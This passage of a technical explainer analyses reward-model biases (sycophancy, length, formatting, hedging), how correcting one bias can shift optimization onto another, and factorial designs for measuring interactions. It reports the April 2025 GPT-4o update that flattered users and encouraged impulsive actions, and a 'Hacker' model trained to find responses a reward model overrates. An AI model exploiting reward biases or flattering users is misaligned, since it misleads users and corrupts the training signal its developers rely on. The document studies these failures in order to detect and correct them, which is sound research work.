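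The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The reward model could have learned interactions, yet its accuracy was only slightly higher, so interactions can't have added much to it. But an interaction confined to uncommon responses would barely change overall accuracy.

The study also shows how correlated features make separate effects hard to estimate. GPT-4 rated agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with beliefs the user only implied as two features. The estimates of their weights had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, so the data fit almost as well with a somewhat larger weight on one and a smaller weight on the other. Sharma and colleagues report the combined effect of the two. The correlation reflects uncertainty about how much each feature contributes,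 not a bonus for having both.

Their tests of the reward model used to train Claude 2 are more direct. Best-of-N selection with this model gave more truthful responses when the reward model was given a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Stronger optimization increased some forms of sycophancy but reduced others.

### Does agreement earn more in a long or persuasive response?

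Sharma and colleagues also compared convincingly written responses that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with responses that corrected it. People and reward models tended to prefer the correction but sometimes chose the sycophantic response. Outweighing or masking could explain these choices, as with a formatted wrong answer that beats a plain correct one. Amplification could too, if arguing well for the mistaken belief increased the reward for agreement. The preference rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

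The nearest evidence from a reward model comes from Beigi and colleagues, who trained a language model, the Hacker, to find responses that a fixed reward model overrated. A classifier, the Auditor, learned to detect these responses from the reward model's internal activations just before the final score. According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution*, responses that exploited sycophancy and responses that exploited length had nearly identical activations. An Auditor trained on one kind could detect the other, and a policy trained to exploit one also increased the other.

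Similar activations do not imply an interaction. In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of these activations, $r = w\cdot h$, plus perhaps a constant. If $h_{00}$ to $h_{11}$ are the activations for the four combinations of agreement and length, the interaction is

$$I = w\cdot(h_{11}-h_{10}-h_{01}+h_{00})$$

Suppose agreement and length each produce the same change in the activations. If both together produce twice that change, the interaction term I is zero. Beigi and colleagues compared separate exploits and did not measure the joint change.

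One exploit can also spill over into the other without an interaction between them. If a policy's longer responses also tend to agree more with the user, a reward for length alone will increase agreement, as in the covariance forecast for headers and lists. But this spillover doesn't occur in every setting. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, sycophancy did not change significantly.

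A limited literature search found no experiment that varies agreement and length independently and reports a reward model's scores for all four combinations. It therefore found no direct evidence for or against the claim that agreement raises a reward model's score more in long responses than in short ones.

### Four responses per prompt

A direct test needs a prompt in which the user states a belief, and four responses to that prompt. Suppose the user thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. One short response says it isn't, and another says it is. Each long response repeats one of the short ones, then adds the same passage of about 150 words on how the wall was built. Adding the same passage keeps the length edit identical, whereas a free rewrite might add more praise to the agreeing response.

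Agreement and factual error still occur together in these responses because the user is wrong. To separate them, the tester can score the same four responses again with a prompt that asks the question without stating a belief. The next table gives invented scores for both prompts.

| Prompt | Short, correct | Short, wrong | Long, correct | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User believes the wrong claim | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
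| User states no belief | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In this example, extra length reduces the penalty for a factual error but doesn't change the reward for agreeing with the user. When the user states a belief in the wrong claim, the wrong answer scores 0.6 points below the correct one in the short version and 0.2 points below it in the long version. When the user states no belief, the gaps are 1.1 and 0.7 points. Length therefore narrows the gap by 0.4 points in both cases, and the stated belief narrows it by 0.5 points at either length. A tester with only the four scores from the stated-belief case might wrongly conclude that length increases the reward for agreement.

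Subtracting the second contrast from the first gives the interaction between agreement and length, which is zero here. The calculation compares scores only within each prompt because Bradley-Terry training does not determine the difference between scores for different prompts.

If the interaction varied between prompts with a standard deviation of one point, a tester would need about 200 prompts, or 1,600 reward-model scores, for an 80% chance of detecting an average interaction of 0.2 points. The questions should also vary in how much explanation a correct answer needs, since this may have reversed the relation between sycophancy and length in the observational studies.

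Persuasive writing is harder to combine with agreement in this way, because an argument for a false claim can't use the same words as an argument for a true one. A tester could add the same confident phrases to both, but this would measure the effect of tone rather than of a convincing argument.

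## What happens when one failure is corrected and training continues

A developer who finds that a reward model favors long responses may correct that bias and continue training. Tests can then show no length bias even though the new policy gets worse, because the correction has made another bias more rewarding to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper named after this shift, explains why tests can miss it. The paper distinguishes the audit distribution (the fixed set of responses used to test the reward model) from the responses a policy produces after training against that model.

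### Two biases that offset each other

Suppose a policy can answer a question bluntly or give a careful answer that includes caveats and is 50 tokens longer. The reward model adds 1 point per 100 tokens and subtracts 0.3 points for hedging (these figures are invented), so the careful answer scores 0.2 points higher. When the developer removes the length bonus, the careful answer scores 0.3 points lower than the blunt one.

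If the policy originally wrote both answers equally often, the formula for ideal training, with β at 0.25, predicts careful answers 69% of the time under the original reward model and 23% under the corrected one. Tests on matched pairs would find no new failure. Length now has no effect, as intended, and hedging lowers the score by 0.3 points both before and after the correction. The two features don't interact. The reward model was always biased against hedging, but the length bonus outweighed that bias because hedged answers were longer.

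How far the policy shifts depends on which features occur together in its responses. Lamparth and colleagues calculate this for a simplified case in which features are normally distributed and the reward adds them up. If a correction removes a bonus of $g_i$ per unit of feature $i$, the average amount of feature $k$ in the trained policy's responses changes by

$$\Delta_k = -\frac{g_i}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_k,\phi_i)$$

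where $\phi_i$ and $\phi_k$ are the amounts of the two features and the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. This is the covariance forecast that Wang and colleagues used for headers and lists, with 1/β in place of their fitted κ. If longer answers tend to sound less confident, the covariance is negative, and removing a length bonus makes the policy more confident. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same.

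In this simplified case, the reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction, so Lamparth and colleagues' description of optimization pressure moving from one feature to another is only a metaphor. The description can become literally true when the training software divides rewards by their spread, a common way to keep training stable. If the correction narrows the spread, the division gives every remaining feature more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

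### The correction and its possible outcomes

To correct a bias, the developer first estimates how strongly the reward model relies on each feature. Lamparth and colleagues use a linear regression of the score on all listed features over the audit distribution. If $g_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$, the corrected score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

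Running the same regression on the corrected scores gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature $i$ and leaves every other coefficient unchanged, so a test for length bias on those responses is guaranteed to pass.

The paper instead classifies corrections by their effects after training. It compares a policy trained against the corrected reward with one trained against the original, and checks for changes in the true reward (the quality the developer wants) and in any other biased features.

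| True reward | No other biased feature changes | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction would help. Or the feature may have carried useful information, as length does when a question needs a thorough answer. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting different fractions of the estimated bias. If some fraction improves on the original policy, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, the correction removed something useful.

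The right-hand column is broader than its labels suggest because it counts changes in either direction. For example, a length correction that improved responses and also reduced a second bias, overconfidence, would be labeled a "contaminated" success. Readers therefore need the direction of each change as well as the label.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues produced a harmful substitution with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

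$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Raising λ from 0 to 8 had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
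| Chance that a correct answer carries higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form trivia questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | No change | No change |

In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning alone. A multiple-choice knowledge test would not have detected the damage. Confidence plausibly rose because caveats take up words and every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested already scored hedged answers lower. Sycophancy did not change significantly, even though the Reddit responses that endorsed a poster's behavior tended to be shorter.

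It is less clear that the shift toward confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. A model trained to write less may also skip steps that help it reach the right answer. The accuracy loss would then be overcorrection, but the classification would still label the result harmful substitution because it records only that confidence rose and accuracy fell.

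The penalty was also fixed rather than estimated from this reward model's length bias. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens is worth 2.7 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 94% preference for the shorter response. That is a strong incentive, especially since the recent Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested on mathematics problems seemed to penalize length already. The experiment shows that a heavy length penalty can damage confidence and accuracy in a 3-billion-parameter model, but not that removing exactly the measured bias would do the same.

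In a second example of an unintended shift, Wang and colleagues altered reward models so that they rewarded closing summaries more and headers less, which led to runaway response length.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-N selection to re-evaluate two published corrections on five reward models. One correction, from Fein and colleagues (a team that included three of the same researchers), uses a linear probe to find a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks a bias, then removes that direction. It still improved results on four of the five models.

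*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects length bias without retraining the reward model. The method estimates the average score at each response length, giving more weight to responses of similar length, and subtracts that average from each response's score. Processing 300,000 scored responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor. On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. Training language models on the corrected scores also led to higher length-controlled win rates, which adjust for response length, in all four combinations of language model and reward model.

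In the re-evaluation on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. This correlation was calculated across responses to different prompts, but best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left all four recent reward models with a negative correlation, which was stronger than the original in three of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it left all five models with a positive correlation, which was stronger than before in the four recent ones.

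The invented example below shows how this can happen. Length does not affect how the reward model scores answers to the same prompt, but answers to prompt B tend to be longer and score higher.

| Response | Length (words) | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt A, longer | 200 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Prompt B, shorter | 300 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Prompt B, longer | 400 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

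A straight line fitted to the original scores rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but the shorter answer now scores 0.8 points higher on both prompts. The correction has created a length penalty in a model that had no length bias. If the longer answers had come from harder prompts with lower scores, the same procedure would have created a length bonus, which may be what happened on GSM8K. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the bias, which avoids the problem.

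The effect on the selected responses was mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of the losses were too large to attribute to noise. Since the researchers did not measure other biased features in these tests, either overcorrection or harmful substitution could have caused the losses.

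Huang and colleagues also assume that the bias depends on length alone, which rules out interactions with other features. In an invented example, length adds 0.6 points to a plain response but only 0.2 to a formatted one, and a quarter of the audit responses are formatted. The average length bonus is 0.5. After the developer removes that average, length still adds 0.1 points to plain responses but subtracts 0.3 from formatted ones. These effects average to zero over the audit distribution, but a policy that formats every response loses 0.3 points for length.

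### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a success by the survey's definition. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the survey's own re-evaluation. Another 12 tested trained policies or selected responses and reported improvements, but did not track a stated list of other biased features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in a policy's responses.

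This is evidence of a gap in testing, but it doesn't show that most corrections fail. The standard is demanding, and the researchers who set it also judged who met it. A developer can reasonably adopt a correction that improves a policy overall before anyone has checked every side effect. But the gap matters especially for length corrections, because the GRPO experiment found a side effect on confidence.

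### What tests on a fixed set cannot establish

More thorough testing on the audit distribution would not show which outcome a correction will produce. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and the same correction can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting policy, while every possible score on the audit distribution stays the same. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every audit response.

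The proof uses a reward model that adds up three features, here called length, confidence and quality. Only quality counts towards the true reward, and the correction removes length. In the audit distribution the three features are uncorrelated. The four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two, and the formula for $\Delta_k$ gives the results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence (× 1/β) | Change in true reward (× 1/β) | Outcome |
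|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof also works with any small positive number in place of 0.25. In the third row, true reward falls because the starting policy's longer responses tended to be better. Confidence falls too, so this "substitution" weakens the second bias instead of strengthening it. If the correlation between length and confidence were changed to −0.5, confidence would rise and the proof would still hold.

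The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal policy exactly. Scores and features must be bounded, no feature may duplicate others, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is fragile for features that count items in a response, since a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks. The proof also requires the audit distribution to differ from the starting policy's outputs, as is normal for public benchmarks.

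The paper's result is an existence result, so it doesn't show how often real policies differ enough to change the outcome. Some evidence suggests that they do. The paper cites a RewardBench 2 finding that high benchmark scores can fail to carry over to reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. But the same benchmark predicted results on other tasks well for best-of-N selection, so a fixed test set can be a useful guide, though it isn't enough to certify a correction.

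The theorem still applies when a fixed test set covers more combinations of features. Even if a suite covered every combination of length, formatting, sycophancy and factual error, its results would still be scores on an audit distribution. They could not establish that a length correction will succeed for a given policy, because they don't measure how length and other features occur together in that policy's responses.

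Combined tests can reveal interactions. The theorem does not rule this out, since the reward model in its proof has none. An interaction contrast depends only on the scores that the reward model gives to four versions of a response, so a tester can calculate it without training a policy. In the earlier example, the length bonus was 0.6 for plain responses and 0.2 for formatted ones. A test that crossed length with formatting would show that a single correction of 0.5 does not suit both. Combined tests can therefore show that a correction is wrong for some responses, although they can't establish that it is right for a policy.

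### Testing the policy as well

A second theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* states that testers can identify the outcome of a correction if they measure true reward and every other biased feature in the responses of two policies, one trained with the correction and one without. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. Nobody can measure true reward directly for open-ended questions, so testers need a substitute such as factual accuracy or an independent judge. They can also rule out shifts only onto the features they measured.

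Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend that developers report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. The spread matters because halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on ideal training as doubling β.

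A less demanding option is to audit responses written by the starting policy. The theorem about fixed sets does not apply here, because a tester who knows β can weight each response as ideal training would and estimate the outcome without training. The estimate becomes unreliable if the trained policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely writes. Wang and colleagues' covariance forecasts, which also relied on the starting policies' own responses, suggest that this approach is useful but limited, since they held up for formatting and length but not for quality.

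### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failed update to ChatGPT raised a similar problem outside research. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the length bonus that offset a penalty for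 hedging, except that OpenAI was adding improvements rather than trying to correct a bias.

Changes that each pass when tested alone can cause a failure together without interacting. Suppose the original reward model subtracts 1.0 point for sycophancy and each of three changes adds 0.4 back (invented figures). Any one change leaves a penalty of 0.6, and any two leave 0.2, but all three turn it into a bonus of 0.2. Each change adds the same 0.4 whether or not the others are present.

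OpenAI tested the combined changes before releasing the update. It normally tests many adjustments separately, combines them and then evaluates the combined model. The offline evaluations of this update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, so testing the combination could not measure that failure. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

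OpenAI's account is weak evidence about the cause. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the changes "may have played a part". It also says memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier explanation, which a user reposted on OpenAI's community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. The two explanations are compatible, since the feedback signal was one of the changes, but they differ on whether that signal could have caused the problem by itself.

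OpenAI could have tested how the combination of changes affected sycophancy by training versions of the model with different subsets of the changes and measuring sycophancy in each. Testing every subset of three changes would require eight versions, including one with none of them. OpenAI reports no such comparison and gives no figures for sycophancy before or after the update, so its view that the combination played a role remains an informed suspicion.

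## Factorial experiments on reward scores

Testing every subset of OpenAI's three changes would have meant training eight models. The same kind of experiment takes far less compute on a reward model, because each combination only requires scoring another version of a response. Statisticians call an experiment that covers every combination a full factorial design. With four features, each present or absent, the design has 16 versions, or cells, and their scores give the effect of each feature and every interaction among them. The hard parts are writing versions that differ only as intended and collecting enough responses, since measuring an interaction usually takes many more than measuring a single feature's effect.

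### Sixteen versions of one answer

Suppose a user writes, "Nepal seems like the best place for a first trek. How high is Mount Everest?" The base answer is "Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high." A tester can lengthen it with 100 words on how surveyors measure mountains, format it with a heading and a bold phrase, add a sentence agreeing that Nepal is the best place for a first trek, and introduce an error by changing 8,849 to 8,489.

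Unlike in the Great Wall example, the user's opinion and the planted error are about different subjects, so a response can agree with the user without containing the error, or contain the error without agreeing.

Building answers from fixed parts keeps each edit the same in every cell. A language model asked to rewrite the answer produces more natural text but often changes other things too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy example, an answer about exercise grows from 9 words to 24 and loses its mention of research.

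The order of the edits can matter too. If the rewriter first lengthens the answer and adds that Everest is 29,032 feet high, changing only the figure in metres leaves a true height next to a false one. The long wrong answer then contradicts itself, while the short one doesn't. If the tester plants the error first, the rewriter may correct it while lengthening the text. The tester can avoid both problems by lengthening the answer with a passage that doesn't mention the height. If rewriting is unavoidable, the tester can make some of the versions with both edits in each order and compare their scores.

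### Checking the edits

Adding a sentence of agreement makes a response longer, so to separate the effect of agreement from that of length, the versions without it need a neutral sentence with the same number of words, such as a remark that Nepal has many trekking routes. Zhou and colleagues control length more loosely in their tests of other biases, keeping only pairs in which the rejected response is at most twice as long as the chosen one. A 300-word rejected response can therefore still be paired with a 150-word chosen one.

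Testers can find many unintended changes with simple counts. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, count characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and the share of a response's words that also occur in the prompt. They use the counts to locate biases inside reward models, but a tester can use them to compare cells. Wang and colleagues applied a strict version of this check to the deletion pairs on which they trained their reward models, keeping a pair only if the edit changed none of the other listed features.

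An interaction test should check the interaction contrast of each count. If agreement adds 15 words to both the short and the long answer, the contrast in words is zero. The extra words distort the measured effect of agreement, but not its interaction with length, provided each word changes the score by the same amount. If agreement adds 15 words to the short answer and 40 to the long one, the contrast is 25 unplanned words, whose effect on the score could be mistaken for amplification.

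Counts can't show whether a planted error is still there. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports such a failure in a study of LLM judges. Language models wrote false answers in Turkish for the judges to compare with correct ones. A five-token limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts also cut off everything one of these models wrote. Of its supposedly false answers, 81% were the opening words of a pleasantry and 12% repeated the correct answer.

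One judge appeared to do 32 points worse in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500, but vanished when a different model wrote the false answers, which looked like evidence of an interaction between writer and judge. Ballı found a fault only by reading the answers. After the repair, the judge's selection accuracy on the original writer's items rose from 61% to 100%.

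Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every condition before calculating anything. If a fraction p of the items is faulty, the number needed to see at least one with probability C is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Finding at least one faulty item with 99% confidence requires reading 13 items when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. Reading 20 would catch a gross failure like Ballı's but would miss a fault affecting 10% of items about one time in eight.

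Even a small share of faulty rewrites can distort the contrast. Suppose an error lowers the score by 1.8 points at any length, but the rewriter accidentally corrected it in 10% of the long wrong answers. Their average score rises by 0.18 points, and the contrast wrongly shows that length reduces the penalty for an error by that amount. So if a language model did the rewriting, people should check that the error is still present in every long wrong answer, not just in a sample. They should also confirm that the other claims are still true.

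Mechanical edits need less reading. Ballı wrote a script to change a number in each of 50 sentences but deliberately had it skip 20 of them, and comparing the text before and after caught all 20. The comparison only shows whether the text changed, so someone still has to confirm that the new number makes the answer wrong.

### Rewriting every version

Language models also make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the double-rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to cancel out such changes.

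Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on film reviews, using the reward model FsfairX. They measured how starting a review with a vowel affected its score, which it should not, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the data set, the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero.

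The same habit can create a false interaction. Suppose a tester leaves the base answer untouched, makes each single edit with one rewrite and the joint edit with two, and neither feature affects the score. With the scores from the typo example, the table would be:

| | Without feature B | With feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Without feature A | −7.6 (original, with typos) | −5.6 (one rewrite) |
| With feature A | −5.6 (one rewrite) | −5.6 (two rewrites) |

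The contrast is −5.6 + 5.6 + 5.6 − 7.6 = −2.0, which looks like a large saturation even though neither feature affects the score. This happens because the first rewrite fixes the typos, leaving none for the second to fix. Rewriting every version the same number of times, including the one with neither feature, removes this error.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and the reward model must simply add the value of those changes to the rest of the score. The second assumption rules out interactions between the feature and the unintended changes, which is a problem when studying interactions. For example, if typos halve the reward for formatting, double rewriting measures that reward only in clean text. The vowel test can't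 show how serious this problem is, because the feature it uses should have no effect with or without typos.

### How many responses an interaction needs

Shinoda and colleagues illustrate formatting bias with two answers about why leaves change color. FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a long answer with bold type and a false claim about an "autumn hormone", and −3.0468 to a short, plain and correct one. An interaction contrast requires four scores, and this example provides two of them.

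The gap between the two answers' scores may also come from rounding. The published scores match multiples of 1/64, the spacing between numbers of this size in bfloat16, a compact format common in language models. These two scores differ by 1/64. Rounding four such scores can shift a contrast by up to 1/32 of a point, so a tester looking for small interactions should run the model at higher precision.

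Most of the noise, however, comes from differences between prompts and between wordings. Suppose a tester writes n separate responses for each cell of a two-by-two table, and the scores within a cell have standard deviation s. Each cell average has variance $s^2/n$, and the interaction contrast combines four of them. The main effect of a feature, meaning its effect averaged over both levels of the other feature, is half of a similar combination, so it has a quarter of the variance:

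$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{main effect})=\frac{s^2}{n},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(I)=\frac{4s^2}{n}$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the interaction needs 16 times as many responses to reach the same ratio. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) made this calculation well known.

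Suppose s is 1 point, the main effect is 0.4 and the interaction is 0.2. To have an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. This requires 49 responses per cell for the main effect and 784 for the interaction.

A tester who stopped at 49 would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. A significant result would also be misleading, because only an overestimate can reach significance in a sample that small. In Gelman's simulation, the average significant estimate was more than three times the true value, which here would mean an estimate of about 0.7 points instead of 0.2.

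The factor is 16 only if the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If they are equal, the factor is 4, and if the interaction is twice as large, both need the same sample size. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for medical trials, where the required sample size quadruples each time the interaction halves.

A test for masking is easier to plan from the penalty for an error in plain text. If formatting reduces that penalty by a fraction $m$, the interaction is $m$ times the penalty. Measuring the interaction with the same relative precision as the penalty takes $2/m^2$ times as many responses per cell.

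| Effect of formatting on the penalty for an error | Responses per cell, compared with measuring the penalty alone |
|---|---|
| Turns it into an equal bonus | 0.5 times |
| Removes it | 2 times |
| Reduces it by 70% | 4 times |
| Reduces it by half | 8 times |
| Reduces it by a third | 18 times |

The 70% row matches an example from Data Colada, a blog on research methods, in which a study with 100 participants across two cells needs a follow-up with 800 across four. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* likewise bases its recommendations on whether the second factor reverses, removes or only weakens an effect. Partial masking, probably the most plausible kind in a reward model, requires a large sample to detect.

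Data Colada also describes the common mistake of concluding that an effect differs between two conditions because it is significant in only one of them. For example, a reward model might penalize errors by 0.50 points in plain text and 0.35 in formatted text, each with a standard error of 0.20. Only the first penalty is significant, but the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.28 and could easily be noise.

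### The same base answers in every cell

These sample sizes assume that each cell contains unrelated responses. Using every base answer in all four cells needs far fewer, because whatever makes one prompt's scores higher than another's cancels out of the contrast. If the scores of any two versions of an answer have correlation ρ, both variances shrink by the same factor:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{main effect})=\frac{s^2(1-\rho)}{n},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(I)=\frac{4s^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

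With a correlation of 0.9, the example needs 79 base answers instead of 784 responses per cell. The correlation may well be high in a reward model, since Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's overall score level arbitrary. But the interaction still needs 16 times the sample of a main effect twice its size, because sharing base answers makes both easier to measure.

Using different texts in different cells can also bias the result. Ballı asked LLM judges to choose between a correct answer in plain text and the same answer with a bullet in front. For answers of one or two words, the DeepSeek judge chose the bulleted version 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. For Turkish answers of at least 16 words, it did so 81% of the time. The GLM judge's rate fell as answers got longer, from about 90% to 65%.

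Differences between the answers themselves could explain the apparent strong interactions between formatting and length, which run in opposite directions. The long answers were not longer versions of the short ones, and many of the short Turkish answers were the truncated fragments. The gap between 24% and 43% at the same length suggests that something besides length affected the DeepSeek judge. Ballı also showed the two versions in a fixed order, so a judge that favors one position when the contents are identical would appear to have a formatting preference. Using the same answers at both lengths and in both orders would remove these explanations.

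Shared base answers also let the tester calculate a separate interaction contrast for each prompt. The average contrast can be zero because the features never interact, or because they amplify each other on half the prompts and saturate on the rest, so testers should report the spread as well. Part of that spread comes from wording. To measure that part, the tester can write two independent sets of versions for some prompts and see how much the contrast changes between them. Scoring the same text again would not measure it, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time.

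The sample size is the number of base answers, not the number of scores, because a tester who scores ten rewrites of one answer learns a lot about that answer but very little about other prompts.

### Several interactions in one experiment

A full factorial design with four features can measure all six pairwise interactions with as many responses as a two-by-two experiment would need for one, because every response contributes to every estimate. In the example with unrelated responses, a two-by-two experiment needs 784 responses in each of four cells, or 3,136 in total. Spreading the same total over 16 cells puts 196 responses in each and gives the same precision for all six interactions. Six separate experiments would need 18,816 responses.

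Each of these interactions is an average over the other two features. If length and formatting amplify each other by 0.6 points in correct answers and not at all in wrong ones, their average interaction is 0.3. The difference between correct and wrong answers is a three-way interaction, which the 16 cells can also measure. A tester interested mainly in wrong answers should calculate the interaction for those answers separately, although the estimate will be less precise.

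Using the same base answers in every cell appears to reduce the required sample even further. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a sample of only 20 base answers for the 16-cell design. That is too few if the interaction varies between prompts, because testing more versions of the same 20 answers doesn't measure the interaction on other answers.

Testing six interactions also raises the risk of a false alarm. If no interactions exist and the tests are independent, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one significant result is about 26%. With eight features, and so 28 pairs, it is 76%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result, a slightly easier threshold to the next, and so on until one fails.

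With the correction, a tester needs only about 1.5 times the sample for six tests, and twice the sample for 28, to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given interaction. Alternatively, the tester can use the first experiment only to pick out promising pairs, then test those on new prompts.

### Eight cells instead of sixteen

Full factorial designs grow quickly: ten two-level features would need 1,024 cells. Shinoda and colleagues suppressed five biases at once, with seven possible settings for each, and tried 100 of the 16,807 combinations. They suspect that correcting one bias affected another, but a search for the best setting does not measure such interactions.

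A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of the possible combinations of factors. Let A be length, B formatting, C agreement and D factual error, each coded +1 if present and −1 if absent. The tester runs only the eight of the 16 combinations in which D equals the product ABC. In the invented example below, length adds 0.5 points, formatting adds 0.4, agreement adds 0.3, and an error subtracts 1.8. Agreement also reduces the penalty for an error by 0.8 points, which is the only interaction.

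| Length | Formatting | Agreement | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 2.0 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1.3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 2.9 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 2.8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 2.7 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.2 |

To estimate the interaction between length and formatting, the tester averages the two scores for each combination of those features. The averages are 1.65 with neither, 1.75 with length alone, 1.65 with formatting alone and 2.55 with both. The contrast is 2.55 − 1.75 − 1.65 + 1.65 = 0.8, although length and formatting do not interact in this model.

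The 0.8 comes from the interaction between agreement and error. In these eight cells, length and formatting match (both present or both absent) exactly when agreement and error match, so both interactions are calculated from the same sums and differences. Adding more prompts does not separate them, a problem called aliasing. If length and formatting also saturated by 0.8, the two interactions would cancel, giving an estimate of zero, and both would go unnoticed.

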